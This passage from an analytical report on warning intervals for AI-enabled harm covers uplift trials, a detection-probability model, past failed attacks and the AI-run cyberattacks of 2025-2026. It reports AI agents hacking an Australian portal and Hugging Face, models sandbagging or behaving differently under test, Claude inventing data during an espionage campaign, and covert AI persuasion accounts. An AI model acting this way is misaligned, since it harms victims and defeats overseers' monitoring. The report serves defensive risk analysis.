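Even if each attempt either works or fails, the people who might try range from complete beginners to professional virologists. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that laboratory skill is a spectrum. People can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. As AI improves, it may first help those who are nearly capable already, then people with less and less training. The number of capable people would then grow gradually, even though each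 of them goes abruptly from failing to succeeding.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university-level biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents let experts test many more designs. The few real cases fit this pattern. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of worrying biological research with Claude, and Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that the users were scientists. Trials of novices could therefore miss the first people to become dangerous with AI's help.

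Forecasters also seem to expect the risk of an outbreak to rise gradually as AI helps more novices succeed in the laboratory. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction. The forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI could complete the core laboratory tasks, 0.7% if 25% could, and 1.3% if half could. Across this range, each additional percentage point of novice success raised the estimated risk by about the same amount.

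These are judgements, and the same forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish, but only 5% did. They are still a reasonable challenge to the common view. Biological risk looks like it rises suddenly for one person making one attempt, but it may rise fairly gradually across a whole population.

### Partial help in cyberattacks

UK AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a comparable trial in cyber, testing how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 157 participants tested between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to leading AI models, and all tried to complete three chains of attack on practice systems, which covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting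 software flaws.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so the pattern by skill level is only suggestive. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. AI helped people get started more than it helped them carry out the later steps. Refusals also reduced the benefit, since AI refused at least one request from half of the participants who used it.

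A hacking competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents, suggests the opposite about skill levels. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI and less skilled teams did worse, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the teams with AI may have differed from the others in other ways. The two results could both be true if beginners gain most on easy tasks and experts on hard ones.

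RAND's findings were out of date within a month of publication. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) reports results on the same challenges using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. The agent solved every one in under an hour, with little guidance and no expert prompting, for less than $20 in total. Technical users with August 2025 chatbots had almost never completed the harder chains in eight hours.

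The chain calculation predicts this jump. As late as February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents solved simpler hacking tasks but failed those that needed long planning, and rarely recovered from a mistake. Better models made each step more reliable, and agents that could correct their own errors effectively got extra tries. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI build on progress that a different AI had left in a target system. However, two things changed at once in this comparison, because the models were newer and an agent did the work instead of a person consulting a chatbot. The practice systems also had nobody defending them.

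In cyber, partial help to an attacker often means partial harm. An attacker who only manages to steal passwords can still use or sell them, and a criminal who can't break into a well-protected company can still profit from badly protected ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month, with ransom demands of up to $500,000. Anthropic's Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts linked to malicious cyber activity and question whether technical sophistication is a good guide to how dangerous an attacker is.

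But RAND's 18-point gain doesn't mean 18% more damage, because novices made it on an easy practice chain, and the real targets within their reach may be few or of little value. The harder chains matter more for severe damage, and AI seemed to add nothing on those until it could complete every step itself.

### Putting numbers on cyber thresholds

Company policies give little guidance on how much uplift is too much. Jackson and colleagues compare the cyber thresholds of leading developers and find that most describe a capability in words. Amazon refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker and Microsoft to "meaningful uplift" for one of low to medium skill. A tester cannot determine from either phrase whether an 18-point gain on an easy task counts. Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes, such as large-scale fraud, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledge cyber risk without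 setting thresholds.

Jackson and colleagues propose quantitative thresholds based on Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that lead to it. Their case study is phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Suppose, for illustration, that AI lets criminals send ten times as many messages and doubles the share that fool their readers, while better filters halve the share that arrive. The number of victims rises tenfold. A regulator could set a limit on the expected loss and update its estimate of that loss as evidence came in. A capability test alone would not measure the volume of messages or the effect of the filters.

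The method works better for gradual harm than for sudden harm. In a phishing model, a small error in one probability causes a similarly small error in the result. In a chain of 32 steps that must all succeed, estimating 97% per step when the truth is 95% doubles the predicted success rate, from 19% to 38%. Evaluators can rarely measure the success rate of each step that precisely.

### Persuasion and rare extreme events

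Persuasion fits the common view best. Researchers, including Liu and colleagues, usually measure it by how far people's opinions move. A slightly more persuasive model shifts opinions slightly more, or shifts slightly more people. The consequences can still be abrupt, because elections are decided by who gets the most votes. A campaign that moves 1% of voters may change the government, but only if the election is close.

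Cyber has a similar problem, because most attacks do limited damage and a few do an enormous amount. Suppose one successful attack in 10,000 disables something essential, such as a power grid. At 1,000 successful attacks a year, that happens about once a decade. If AI gradually raises the number to 10,000, it happens about once a year. This requires no sudden jump in anyone's skill, and people may have learned from the thousands of smaller incidents that cyberattacks are survivable. Graded harm therefore produces many warnings, but the worst event won't necessarily come last.

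### What each shape means for the warning interval

When harm grows gradually with AI capability, the warning interval opens early because weak AI already does some visible damage. The interval is likely to be long, but it is hard to tell when it closes, since no single increase in persuasion or fraud marks the point at which defences become inadequate.

Harm from AI in cyber began early and could still escalate quickly. Low-skilled criminals were already using AI for extortion in 2025. On RAND's harder challenges, AI went from almost universal failure to complete success in about eight months, from the chatbots of August 2025 to the agents of April 2026. Solving a practice challenge is not a loss of containment, but a defender who needed 18 months to prepare would have started too late if they had waited for AI to complete a hard chain of steps. Scores on individual steps would have given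 earlier notice than the completion rate.

Defenders have the least room to wait in biology, because a single successful attack could be intolerable. Suppose 20 people each attempt a 32-step attack once. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is under 2%. At 90% per step, it is about 50%, even though any one attempt still fails 97% of the time. The closing date could therefore arrive while almost every attempt is still failing, before the success rate per attempt starts to rise steeply. The warning interval could be zero if defenders count only successful attacks as warnings, but much longer if they can also detect failed attempts.

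## How often failed attempts are noticed

An attack that fails or does limited harm gives defenders more time only if someone notices it and works out that AI was involved. A company that blocks an intrusion without recognising the attacker as an AI will repair its own server, but it has no reason to tell anyone else that AI can now carry out such an attack.

### The chance of a warning before the first success

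Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, meaning that it does the harm defenders most want to prevent. Let q be the chance that people notice a failed attempt and correctly attribute it to AI. An attempt then ends in success with probability s, in a noticed failure with probability q(1 − s), or in an unnoticed failure with probability (1 − q)(1 − s). Unnoticed failures change nothing, so the attempts go on until there is either a success or a noticed failure. The chance that the noticed failure comes first is:

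P = q(1 − s) / (s + q(1 − s))

| Success per attempt (s) | Failures noticed (q) | Chance of a warning first (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 10% | 66% |
| 5% | 1% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |

When 5% of attempts succeed, there are on average 19 failures for each success. If people notice one failure in ten, there are 1.9 noticed failures per success, which gives a 66% chance that people notice a failure before the first success. Attribution matters as much as detection. If people notice half of all failures but recognise AI's part in only a fifth of those, q is 10% rather than 50%.

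A jump in capability can remove the warning even if detection gets no worse. If people notice half of all failures, raising s from 5% to 50% cuts the chance of a warning before the first success from 90% to 33%, because attackers fail on average once per success instead of 19 times. Attacks with many steps can produce jumps of this size. In the earlier 32-step example, making each step more reliable raised overall success from 3% to 72%, which cuts the chance of a warning from 93% to 16%.

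The formula assumes actors keep trying for as long as necessary. For an actor who tries only once, the chance of a warning is q(1 − s), or 9.5% when s is 5% and q is 10%. With two tries it is about 18%. Most such actors do no harm and leave no trace, but if one succeeds at the first try, any earlier warning has to come from someone else's failed attempt.

It also assumes that observers' chance of noticing each failure is independent of whether they noticed the others. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that they can recognise a certain kind of attack and notice every failure, and a 90% chance that they can't and notice none. They still notice 10% of failures on average, but the chance of a warning drops from 66% to 9.5%, because observers who miss the first failure will miss all the later ones too.

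### Intruders in computer networks

Cyber has the best data, because computers log activity automatically and security companies publish what they find. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median dwell time, or how long an intruder is in a network before being detected, was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days. Mandiant (2026) links the rise to intruders who hide in devices at the edge of a network, which typically lack standard monitoring. One hidden access program, BRICKSTORM, stayed in place for nearly 400 days in some cases. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so the record of the original break-in would have been gone for about ten months by the time anyone looked.

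These figures don't give a value for q, because they cover only successful intrusions that somebody eventually found. Counting the ones nobody found would presumably make the typical delay longer. Victims are getting better at noticing intrusions, though. In 52% of Mandiant's investigations, the organisation itself found the first evidence, up from 43% in 2024. A delay of two weeks matters little when safeguards take a year to build, but a delay of 400 days could use up the whole warning interval.

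Recognising AI's part in an intrusion is harder. Logs list the commands an intruder ran, but usually not whether a person or a model chose them. Malware that contacts a language model while it runs is one exception, and Kutscher names two examples. Anthropic could identify GTG-1002, the largely automated campaign it reported in 2025, because the attackers were using its model. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most still came from human and systemic failures. That may well be right, but investigators who see only the victim's network would struggle to check this.

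### Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological attacks

Biology has few known cases, and the most informative one predates modern AI. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly to spread biological agents in the early 1990s, before its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. According to the review *Anthrax revisited*, Japanese police and intelligence uncovered only a small fragment of the programme. Much of what outsiders know comes from interviews with cult members by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, published in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012).

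In 1990 the Aum Shinrikyo cult sprayed large volumes of what it hoped was botulinum toxin from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, nobody appears to have fallen ill and the authorities noticed nothing. The liquid was almost certainly harmless, so doctors had no patients to report.

People did notice a later attempt. In the summer of 1993 the cult pumped a liquid containing anthrax bacteria to the roof of its eight-storey building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo, and sprayed it over the neighbourhood. Residents made 118 complaints about the smell on 1 July, according to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004). The cult had already refused officials' request to inspect the building. The officials took air samples,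 collected some of the fluid that had run down the outside wall, and refrigerated it for later testing. They found no obvious danger to health, and the next day Asahara agreed to stop the spraying and leave the building.

The public learned what the mist was only in May 1996, when Asahara appeared in court. Scientists received the one remaining sample in November 1999, and bacteria resembling anthrax grew from it overnight. The bacteria turned out to be a vaccine strain that is generally harmless to healthy people, which helps explain why nobody caught the disease. But if a laboratory had found any form of anthrax in the sample in July 1993, the police, who already suspected the cult of abducting people, would have had 20 months' warning before the subway attack.

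More than a hundred people noticed this failure, but q was still effectively zero because nobody suspected a weapon. The cult kept going, and Bleek writes that repeated failure did not discourage its members and that the lack of consequences emboldened them.

The smell probably came from crude methods, so a more competent group might not have drawn any complaints. Greater skill can therefore raise s and lower q at the same time. If better advice from an AI raised an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 20% and cut the share of failures that people notice from 10% to 1%, the chance of a warning before the first successful attack would fall from 66% to 4%.

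### Tracing an outbreak to its cause

Even a biological attack that makes people ill may not quickly be recognised as an attack, let alone as one that involved AI. *Isolated Case of Bioterrorism-related Inhalational Anthrax, New York City, 2001* (Holtz, Ackelsberg and colleagues, 2003) describes the investigation after a hospital employee died of anthrax on 31 October 2001. Investigators interviewed her contacts, searched her belongings, reconstructed her journeys on public transport, looked for other cases near her home and workplace, and took samples from her colleagues and surroundings. They did all this for a single death from a rare disease, in a country already alert to anthrax because someone had been posting it in letters.

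A common or new disease would be much harder to trace. Scientists and governments still dispute the origin of COVID-19, which killed millions of people. Showing that AI had contributed would be even harder, because investigators can't tell from a pathogen's genome whether its maker had help from a chatbot. The best evidence would be the attacker's conversations with the model, if the developer had kept them and could connect them to the outbreak. An attacker could make them harder to connect by splitting the work between several accounts or models.

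### Covert persuasion

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), one model inferred a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. Other models wrote 16 possible replies, which competed in a tournament judged by AI, and the system posted the winner after a random delay. The accounts posed as real people, including a trauma counsellor and a rape survivor.

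The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported 1,783 comments, which earned 137 "deltas", the marks users give to a comment that has changed their view, for a success rate of about 8% per comment. More than 1,600 comments earned no delta, and none of them led to the experiment's discovery. The forum's moderators, in CMV Mod Team (2025), *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, say they found out when the researchers wrote to them on 17 March, after the study had ended, which a hostile campaign would not have done. The moderators told users on 26 April.

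*Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that 21 of the 34 accounts were shadow-banned within two weeks, meaning Reddit hid their posts without telling them. The other 13 carried on. Yet Reddit told 404 Media that it had not known about the experiment (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). It had caught the 21 accounts as rule-breakers of some kind but, as in Kameido, had not made the attribution, in this case to a single AI persuasion effort.

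Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI accounts appealed to authority more often than human commenters did, took a more adversarial tone and relied more on outside sources than on personal experience. A user reading a single reply had little chance of noticing this pattern, though someone who compared hundreds of comments might have spotted it.

A later experiment found much the same about individual users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. These people rated their chatbot only 0.13 points higher, on a five-point scale, for trying to persuade them than people using an unmodified chatbot did. The researchers could detect such a small difference because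 they compared large groups.

The covert arguments also moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. The open conversation was also far easier to recognise as persuasion, raising that rating by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the covert version. The more effective persuasion was therefore easier to notice, whereas one would expect a competent biological attack to be harder to notice. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could regularly put the same questions to a company's chatbot and look for changes that show the company is steering its users. Such audits would not have exposed the Zurich accounts, because everyone on a debating forum is openly trying to persuade, and the accounts had only to hide that they were AI.

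### Agents that leave logs

An agent running on its developer's servers can leave a complete record of its commands, and often of its written reasoning. In principle, this should make q higher for autonomy than for any other domain. But the records help only if someone examines them in time, and OpenAI took 54 days to detect its agent's intrusion into the Australian government portal.

Tests are meant to produce failures that people can study before a model does anything in the real world. They lose much of this value if models behave differently when tested. UK AISI found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but in its testing up to October 2025 it saw none do so unprompted. Some models also recognise tests and change their behaviour. A model that misbehaved only when it thought nobody was watching would produce few failures in tests, and its failures in real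 use would be the hardest to notice. A model that could judge its chances of success might also wait until s was high before trying anything. Such behaviour would make the formula's estimate of the chance of a warning too high, but how far any current model behaves this way is unsettled.

### When misuse moves to open-weight models

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can see failed attempts that the intended victim never notices. The developer can also link requests from the same account, compare them with earlier misuse and ban the user, and it knows that AI was involved. The developer has none of these advantages when an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately.

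Losing the developer's monitoring matters more in domains where victims rarely notice failed attempts. Suppose a developer would notice 40% of failed attempts on its hosted model, independently of whether the victims noticed. If victims notice and correctly attribute 10% of failures, the combined detection rate, q, is 46%. Moving to an open-weight model cuts q to 10%, and if 5% of attempts succeed, the chance of a warning before the first success falls from 90% to 66%. If victims notice only 1% of failures, that chance falls from 89% to 16%. Cyber is probably closer to the first case, since its victims keep their own logs, and Aum's record suggests that biology is closer to the second.

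The move to open-weight models also makes the remaining warnings less representative. Developers of hosted models will still catch careless users, but people who expect to be monitored have the most reason to leave, and the open-weight models they can switch to trail the best closed ones by only months. A fall in detected misuse could then mean that there are fewer attackers or that they have moved elsewhere, and a developer can't tell which from its own records.

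### False alarms

Defenders can usually notice more failed attempts by investigating weaker signals, but this also produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer screens a million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. Its filter flags nine of the ten, along with one in every thousand harmless users. That comes to about 1,009 people, fewer than 1% of whom are planning an attack. If the staff can investigate only 100 of them, chosen at random, they will probably find at most one attacker.

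False alarms are a particular problem in biology, where legitimate scientists ask many of the same questions as an attacker would. In cyber, the speed of attacks may justify accepting more false alarms. Kutscher reports that the median time between a first break-in and the handover to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, and recommends treating even routine malware alerts as urgent. That is reasonable advice for a company protecting its own network, but a regulator who received every such alert would find it very hard to pick out the few that showed something new about AI.

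### What developers now have to report

People who notice a failure may also keep it to themselves, since disclosure can embarrass a company or expose it to lawsuits. But California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), the report must include the date and nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model.

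Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

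In the first prominent test of the California law, the state said that a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to toughen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A threshold that excludes such an event will also exclude many near misses, which may be the only warnings of a rare and severe harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues 2026), a study of how to implement the law, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

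The deadline also runs from discovery, so if the Australian intrusion had qualified, OpenAI could have waited until 26 August to report an event of 18 June without breaking the rule. Employees might raise the alarm sooner, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed who the law protects for doing so. The state can share reports with the legislature, the federal government and other agencies, but they are exempt from California's public records law. Other developers and the public will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. The state could therefore learn of a January incident within weeks, while a company with the same weakness might not hear of it for a year or more.

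## Cyberattacks run by AI, 2025 to 2026

Cyber is the only domain where part of a warning interval can already be dated. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed attacks run largely by AI. Testers have measured the growth of AI's hacking skill since then, and several governments reported a rise in attacks in late 2026. The record does not yet include an end date, so it can give only a minimum length for the interval.

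### The first disclosed attacks

In August 2025, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models, including the case of the criminal who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. Anthropic had identified the case in June and called it "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and leaving the AI to write it. The criminal still directed the operation closely.

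People did much less of the work in the campaign Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected it in mid-September and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after detecting the campaign.

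Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. In one phase, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes. The percentage is a better measure of labour than of control, because the operator's few minutes included the decision to attack.

Claude also made mistakes that limited the campaign. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data. In some cases it reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

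Outside experts had doubts about how much AI attackers could do. The *November cyber roundup* from ICAEW, the British accountancy body, cited a Google research paper which concluded that existing AI attack tools were not very successful and were still at a testing stage. Mandiant was similarly cautious about AI's part in the breaches of 2025. Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% is also hard to check, because the company inferred it from the pace and volume of requests to its own model, and outsiders would need those records to repeat the calculation.

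These doubts are mostly about how effective the campaign was, and even a clumsy attack can be a good warning. If "a handful" means five, about 25 of the 30 attempts failed, and Anthropic was able to study them. But some intrusions had succeeded by the time Anthropic understood the campaign, so the warning came after the first success.

### How fast hacking skill has grown

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' 80% time horizons on self-contained hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes.

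In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The difference matters over a warning interval, because in ten months a 16-minute horizon would grow to 38 minutes at the slower rate and 70 minutes at the faster one.

The models of spring 2026 did better than both rates predicted. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, succeeded every time on all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six. AISI could not tell whether these two models were the start of a faster trend or a single jump. It also could not measure their horizons precisely, because its longest task takes 12 hours and a model that passes every task might handle much longer ones.

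The estimates before the jump are fairly robust, even though they come from a small number of models. AISI's figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. METR's results for software tasks, which require related skills, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. Using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, the AI safety firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The starting year makes a considerable difference, but the three estimates for recent years all lie between four and six months.

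Lyptus also estimated that open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. That is one doubling time, so on average the best open model could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a reasonable objection to treating Mythos as unique, but it does little to undermine the claim that hacking skill had jumped, because AISI found that both models were well above the earlier trend.

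### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range requires a model to combine skills that short tasks test one at a time. The 32-step attack on a corporate network described earlier is an AISI range called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

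A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, finishing it 3 times in 10 would require 96.3% reliability per step, and 6 times in 10 would require 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. However, each version made only ten attempts, so chance could also explain the difference on The Last Ones.

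Both ranges were easier than a real company's network. Models started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and were not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The network has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for both OpenAI models across their completed runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded. The two newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. *AI models crack AISI's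 hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Zorz also lists the ways Zero Energy was still easier than a real target. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small and used no cloud services, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The range had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI was watching for attacks and responding to them.

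The lack of active defenders in the test may matter most, because a security team could interrupt a 15-hour attack while it was still running. However, few teams are that quick, since the intrusions Mandiant investigated went undetected for a median of 14 days. A test with active defenders would be informative only if they responded about as slowly as real ones.

### Tests on real software

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, without planting any flaws for it to find. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the organisations responsible for the products.

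GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol also both attempted Zero Energy, so their results show how much the apparent speed of progress depends on the test. The success rate rose from 15% to 38% on Irregular's separate challenges, but from zero to 100% on Zero Energy, where only a complete attack counts.

GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges that Irregular classed as "Elite", and it failed against fully hardened targets. Its success on Zero Energy is consistent with these failures, because that network was better secured but not fully defended. The model also hardly improved at avoiding detection, the skill an attacker would need most on a network with people on duty. It scored 52% on those tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

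### When attacks began to rise

Officials expected an increase before they saw one. On 22 June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months. Computer Weekly reported in *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) that the agencies called for action before the threat arrived. In August, American agencies described an "active threat" from hackers with AI-generated tools aimed at industrial control equipment. Greig reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (2026) that these hackers were still scouting targets and developing their tools.

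Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but in late September nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Officials said much the same at the start of November, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

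These statements seem to conflict, but they may describe different things. The earlier ones compared the large number of newly discovered flaws with the number that criminals were exploiting, while the November announcement was about attacks on old, familiar weaknesses. Alternatively, the rise may have begun by September, in which case even a specialist government agency took two months to recognise a broad change in its own field.

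The NCSC gave no figures for the rise but explained how the attacks worked. The attackers used software that lets AI agents test an organisation's security against real targets, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the model a target and very basic instructions, and the agent found and used a way in after 90 minutes.

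### Evidence from Japan and the United States

Japan offers the clearest numbers, because companies there must report breaches of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* (2026), by Nippon.com staff, reports that Japan's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June. The monthly figure passed 200 in July and kept rising. It reached 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and the first 16 days of October brought 830 more. The daily average rose from about 10 in September to 52 in that part of October.

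It is less clear how much of this was due to AI. *Double Trouble* attributes many of the breaches to attackers with AI tools, but the regulator's totals do not count those breaches separately. One attack on a cloud provider can also produce reports from many of its customers, so the number of attacks may have grown less than the number of reports. On the other hand, the totals leave out financial and telecommunications companies.

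The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, including governments and police forces. Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the American cyber agency CISA had responded to "numerous" such attacks on public bodies and infrastructure organisations. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents, and people were still choosing the targets and supervising the agents.

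The release of a free tool is a more likely cause of the rise in attacks than open models catching up with closed ones. The FBI traced malicious use of one open-source testing program to August, within weeks of its release in July. The attackers also do not seem to have needed a model as good as Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike described the models it saw in use as older ones with weak safeguards, and the NCSC said that the attack tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The timing does fit the 5.7-month lag between closed and open models, since Mythos Preview appeared in early April and the NCSC dates the rise to late September. If the free tool was the cause, tests of the best models would not have predicted when the attacks increased.

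### The length of the interval so far

About ten months passed between Anthropic's disclosure of GTG-1002 in November 2025 and the rise that the NCSC dates to September 2026. This figure depends on the opening date, so the table counts calendar months from four possible opening dates to the rise and to December 2026.

| Event used as the opening date | Months to September 2026 | Months to December 2026 |
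|---|---|---|
| Anthropic identifies the extortion case, June 2025 | 15 | 18 |
| Anthropic publishes the extortion case, August 2025 | 13 | 16 |
| Anthropic detects GTG-1002, September 2025 | 12 | 15 |
| Anthropic discloses GTG-1002, November 2025 | 10 | 13 |

For anyone outside Anthropic, August 2025 best fits the definition of an opening date, because a government or a hospital could not act on a case it had not heard of. The November disclosure was a stronger warning, because AI had done far more of the work, but it was not the first. The date of the rise is also uncertain. Japan's figures were climbing in July 2026, while the FBI's latest warning describes campaigns since October, so the gap after the November disclosure could be 8 to 11 months.

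The closing date depends on whether defences still work, not on the rise in attacks. If defences still worked in December 2026, the warning interval was still open, and the figures in the last column are minimum lengths. Statisticians call such observations censored.

### Has the closing date passed?

None of the weaknesses that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw attackers exploit was new, and its officials wrote that good practice could prevent nearly all of the attacks. The AI agents were also easy to detect, because they tried everything in quick succession and left many traces. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that AI had left organisations that neglected basic security with less margin for error.

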